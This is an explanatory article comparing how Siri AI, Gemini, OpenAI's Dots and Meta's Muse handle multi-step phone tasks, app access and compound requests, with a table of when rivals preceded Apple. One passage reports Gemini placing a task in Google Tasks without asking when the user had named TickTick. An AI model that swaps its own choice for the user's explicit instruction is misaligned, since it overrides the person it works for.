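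The drawback is that there are many more steps. Ordering a coffee might take 12 taps, while an action called "order coffee" would need only one call. If the agent gets each tap right 99% of the time, and errors are unrelated and it can't correct them, it will complete about 89% of orders. An agent can often notice that it's on the wrong screen and go back, but this takes time.

Siri AI can't operate the screen, as Mayo confirms in *The New Siri AI*, whereas Claude and OpenAI's Codex on a Mac will move the pointer and run commands "until the job is done". When Siri AI has no action for a task, it can often tell the user how to do it by hand.

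Gemini can now operate some apps on Android. In February, *A more intelligent Android on Samsung Galaxy S26* (Brooks, 2026) announced a beta for ordering food, groceries and rides, starting in the United States and Korea. Gemini works in the background while the user does other things on the phone. The announcement includes a footnote with the advice to "supervise closely".

Gemini's task automation opens an app on a virtual screen, taps through it, and stops just before checkout so the user can confirm (Siddiqui, 2026, *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*). It started in March with six apps, including Uber and Starbucks. By November, Google's list had 114 apps for the stable version of Android 17 and 20 more for a test version.

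Gemini could in principle use any app by operating the screen, but Google blocks apps that aren't on the list. In India, for example, Gemini can use the delivery apps Zomato and Blinkit but not their rivals Swiggy and Zepto. Microsoft Word and Outlook are on the list but don't work yet. One reason for the restriction may be the preparation involved. Google says in *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* that it spent months tuning the automation on popular food and ride apps.

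Siri AI users have to wait for developers to declare actions, while Gemini users have to wait for Google to approve apps. Availability also depends on location and device. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini can now use food and ride apps* that the Gemini beta reached the UK, India and Japan in November, for adults with a Pixel 10, Pixel 11 or Galaxy S26.

In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) tried Gemini with groceries, food orders and rides, and found it imperfect but "quite futuristic". These tasks are long, but they don't necessarily involve several commands in one request. Google's examples, "Book a ride home" and "Reorder my last meal", are single commands that take many steps.

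### Dots and the Muse agent

Some agents need even less direction. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots for its more expensive plans. These personal agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases. According to Fortune's December 2026 article *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, they can do this without waiting for a request each time. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month.

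Dots act through the accounts the user connects. To have a Dot find a hotel booking in an email and buy matching train tickets, the user has to give it access to the mailbox and a way to pay. That could be more useful than anything Siri AI can do with the same email, but a misunderstanding could cost the user money.

Meta's Muse agent is a direct competitor. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half. That figure shows interest in Muse but doesn't measure how well it works. If Muse does similar jobs to Dots, it must need similar access to people's accounts.

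Google also has an agent of this kind. In November, Bonggolto's *Google just made its best Gemini agent free* (2026) reported that the agent could shop, call businesses and manage the user's day. AndroidGuys' *Gemini Tasks Goes Free, Bringing Calls, Appointments, and Purchases to More Users* (2026) adds that the free version covers six countries, limits calls and payments, and offers its advanced features first in the United States.

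The number of commands in a sentence matters less for agents like these. A user can say, "Sort out dinner with Anna on Saturday," and leave the agent to choose the steps, such as checking a calendar, booking a table and sending an invitation. Bloomberg's example combines weather, an appointment and a message in one request, but the user still has to think of all three tasks.

### How late was Apple?

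The table shows when each company introduced more capable handling of compound requests, and how long that was before Apple released Siri AI on 14 September 2026.

| Assistant | Date | Example | Kind | Time before Siri AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby (English) | July 2017 | Find photos and create an album | Chained | 9 years 2 months | Samsung |
| Google Home | November 2017 | Turn on the TV and give the forecast | Independent | 8 years 10 months | Android Police |
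| Gemini | January 2025 | Find restaurants and draft a text | Chained | 1 year 8 months | Shroff |
| Alexa+ | February 2025 | Book lunch and text a friend | Chained | About 1 year 7 months | Amazon |

Some of these gaps make Apple look further behind than it was. The Alexa+ date is that of its announcement, and many people waited months to use it. Bixby's date comes from Samsung's own description of a new product. The Google Home date is the fairest, because journalists had the feature working that week. It supports Gurman's "laggard" remark, since Siri could not reliably do in 2025 what a smart speaker had done in 2017.

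Siri AI wasn't ahead of its rivals when it arrived, either. A June hands-on article at techyes.pages.dev (2026) called its abilities "baby's first AI assistant stuff", but stressed how much it mattered that they worked. It also noted that Gemini had for at least a year been able to add several calendar events from one screenshot. Viticci thought Apple's models felt two years old and wrote that the first version of Siri AI couldn't be considered an agent. Mayo liked it much more, but agreed that nothing it did was "cutting-edge".

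### Does access to the phone make up for it?

Viticci also made the best case for Apple, arguing that Siri AI can do more for most people than OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants, despite its weaker models. It is intelligent "enough" for routine tasks and can work across the whole device. Those companies have no operating system of their own, so their assistants are very intelligent inside their own apps but can't do much elsewhere on an iPhone.

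A side-by-side test from June supports him. In *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, Bhutani (2026) asked both assistants to find a restaurant recommended in a text message, check whether it would be open at the weekend, and draft a calendar invitation for lunch. Siri AI found the message, looked up the opening hours and told Bhutani the restaurant was open. He then asked it to draft an email to his contact and schedule the lunch, which it did on the first try.

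Gemini couldn't find the message, even though Bhutani had given it access to Messages. It couldn't find a test invitation in his email either. It got the opening hours right and wrote an email, but it put the text in the chat instead of preparing a draft to send. The attempt took five minutes of back-and-forth.

Bhutani writes that Siri AI needed only "one request", but he also describes giving it a follow-up prompt before it drafted or scheduled anything. Siri AI handled two linked lookups in one request and two actions in another, which is good but short of completing the whole chain in one request. Gemini failed because it couldn't find the user's data, not because it had trouble dividing the request, so the test is better evidence for the value of access to that data than for Apple's handling of compound requests. The test also covered only one task, on an early beta.

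Singh (2026), in *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most*, reached a similar view in October after using Siri AI and Gemini in India. When he asked Gemini to add a task to TickTick, a to-do app, it put the task in Google Tasks without asking. Siri AI could add and manage TickTick entries without him naming the app each time, and could put groceries in his Blinkit cart. Apple's staff in India had worked closely with local developers, and Singh thought Google should do the same.

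Part of that advantage ended about a month after his article, when Gemini's app automation reached India with Blinkit among the supported apps. The October comparison is still useful evidence that access can matter more than intelligence for everyday tasks, but Gemini's arrival in India shows how quickly a rival with its own operating system can catch up.

The argument for Apple works well against OpenAI and Anthropic. Its main weakness is Google, which controls Android and can give Gemini the same kind of access there, along with stronger models. In November, *Gemini Intelligence* (Thirumalai, 2026) announced that Google was extending its newest features to more phones, including the Pixel 10 and the Motorola Signature 27.

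Siri AI has better access partly because Apple doesn't let rival assistants read an iPhone user's messages or act freely in other apps. Apple and EU regulators are in dispute over whether it must allow this. If it had to, an iPhone owner could give the same compound request to Siri AI, Gemini and ChatGPT with the same data available to each, and Siri AI's weaker models would matter a good deal more.
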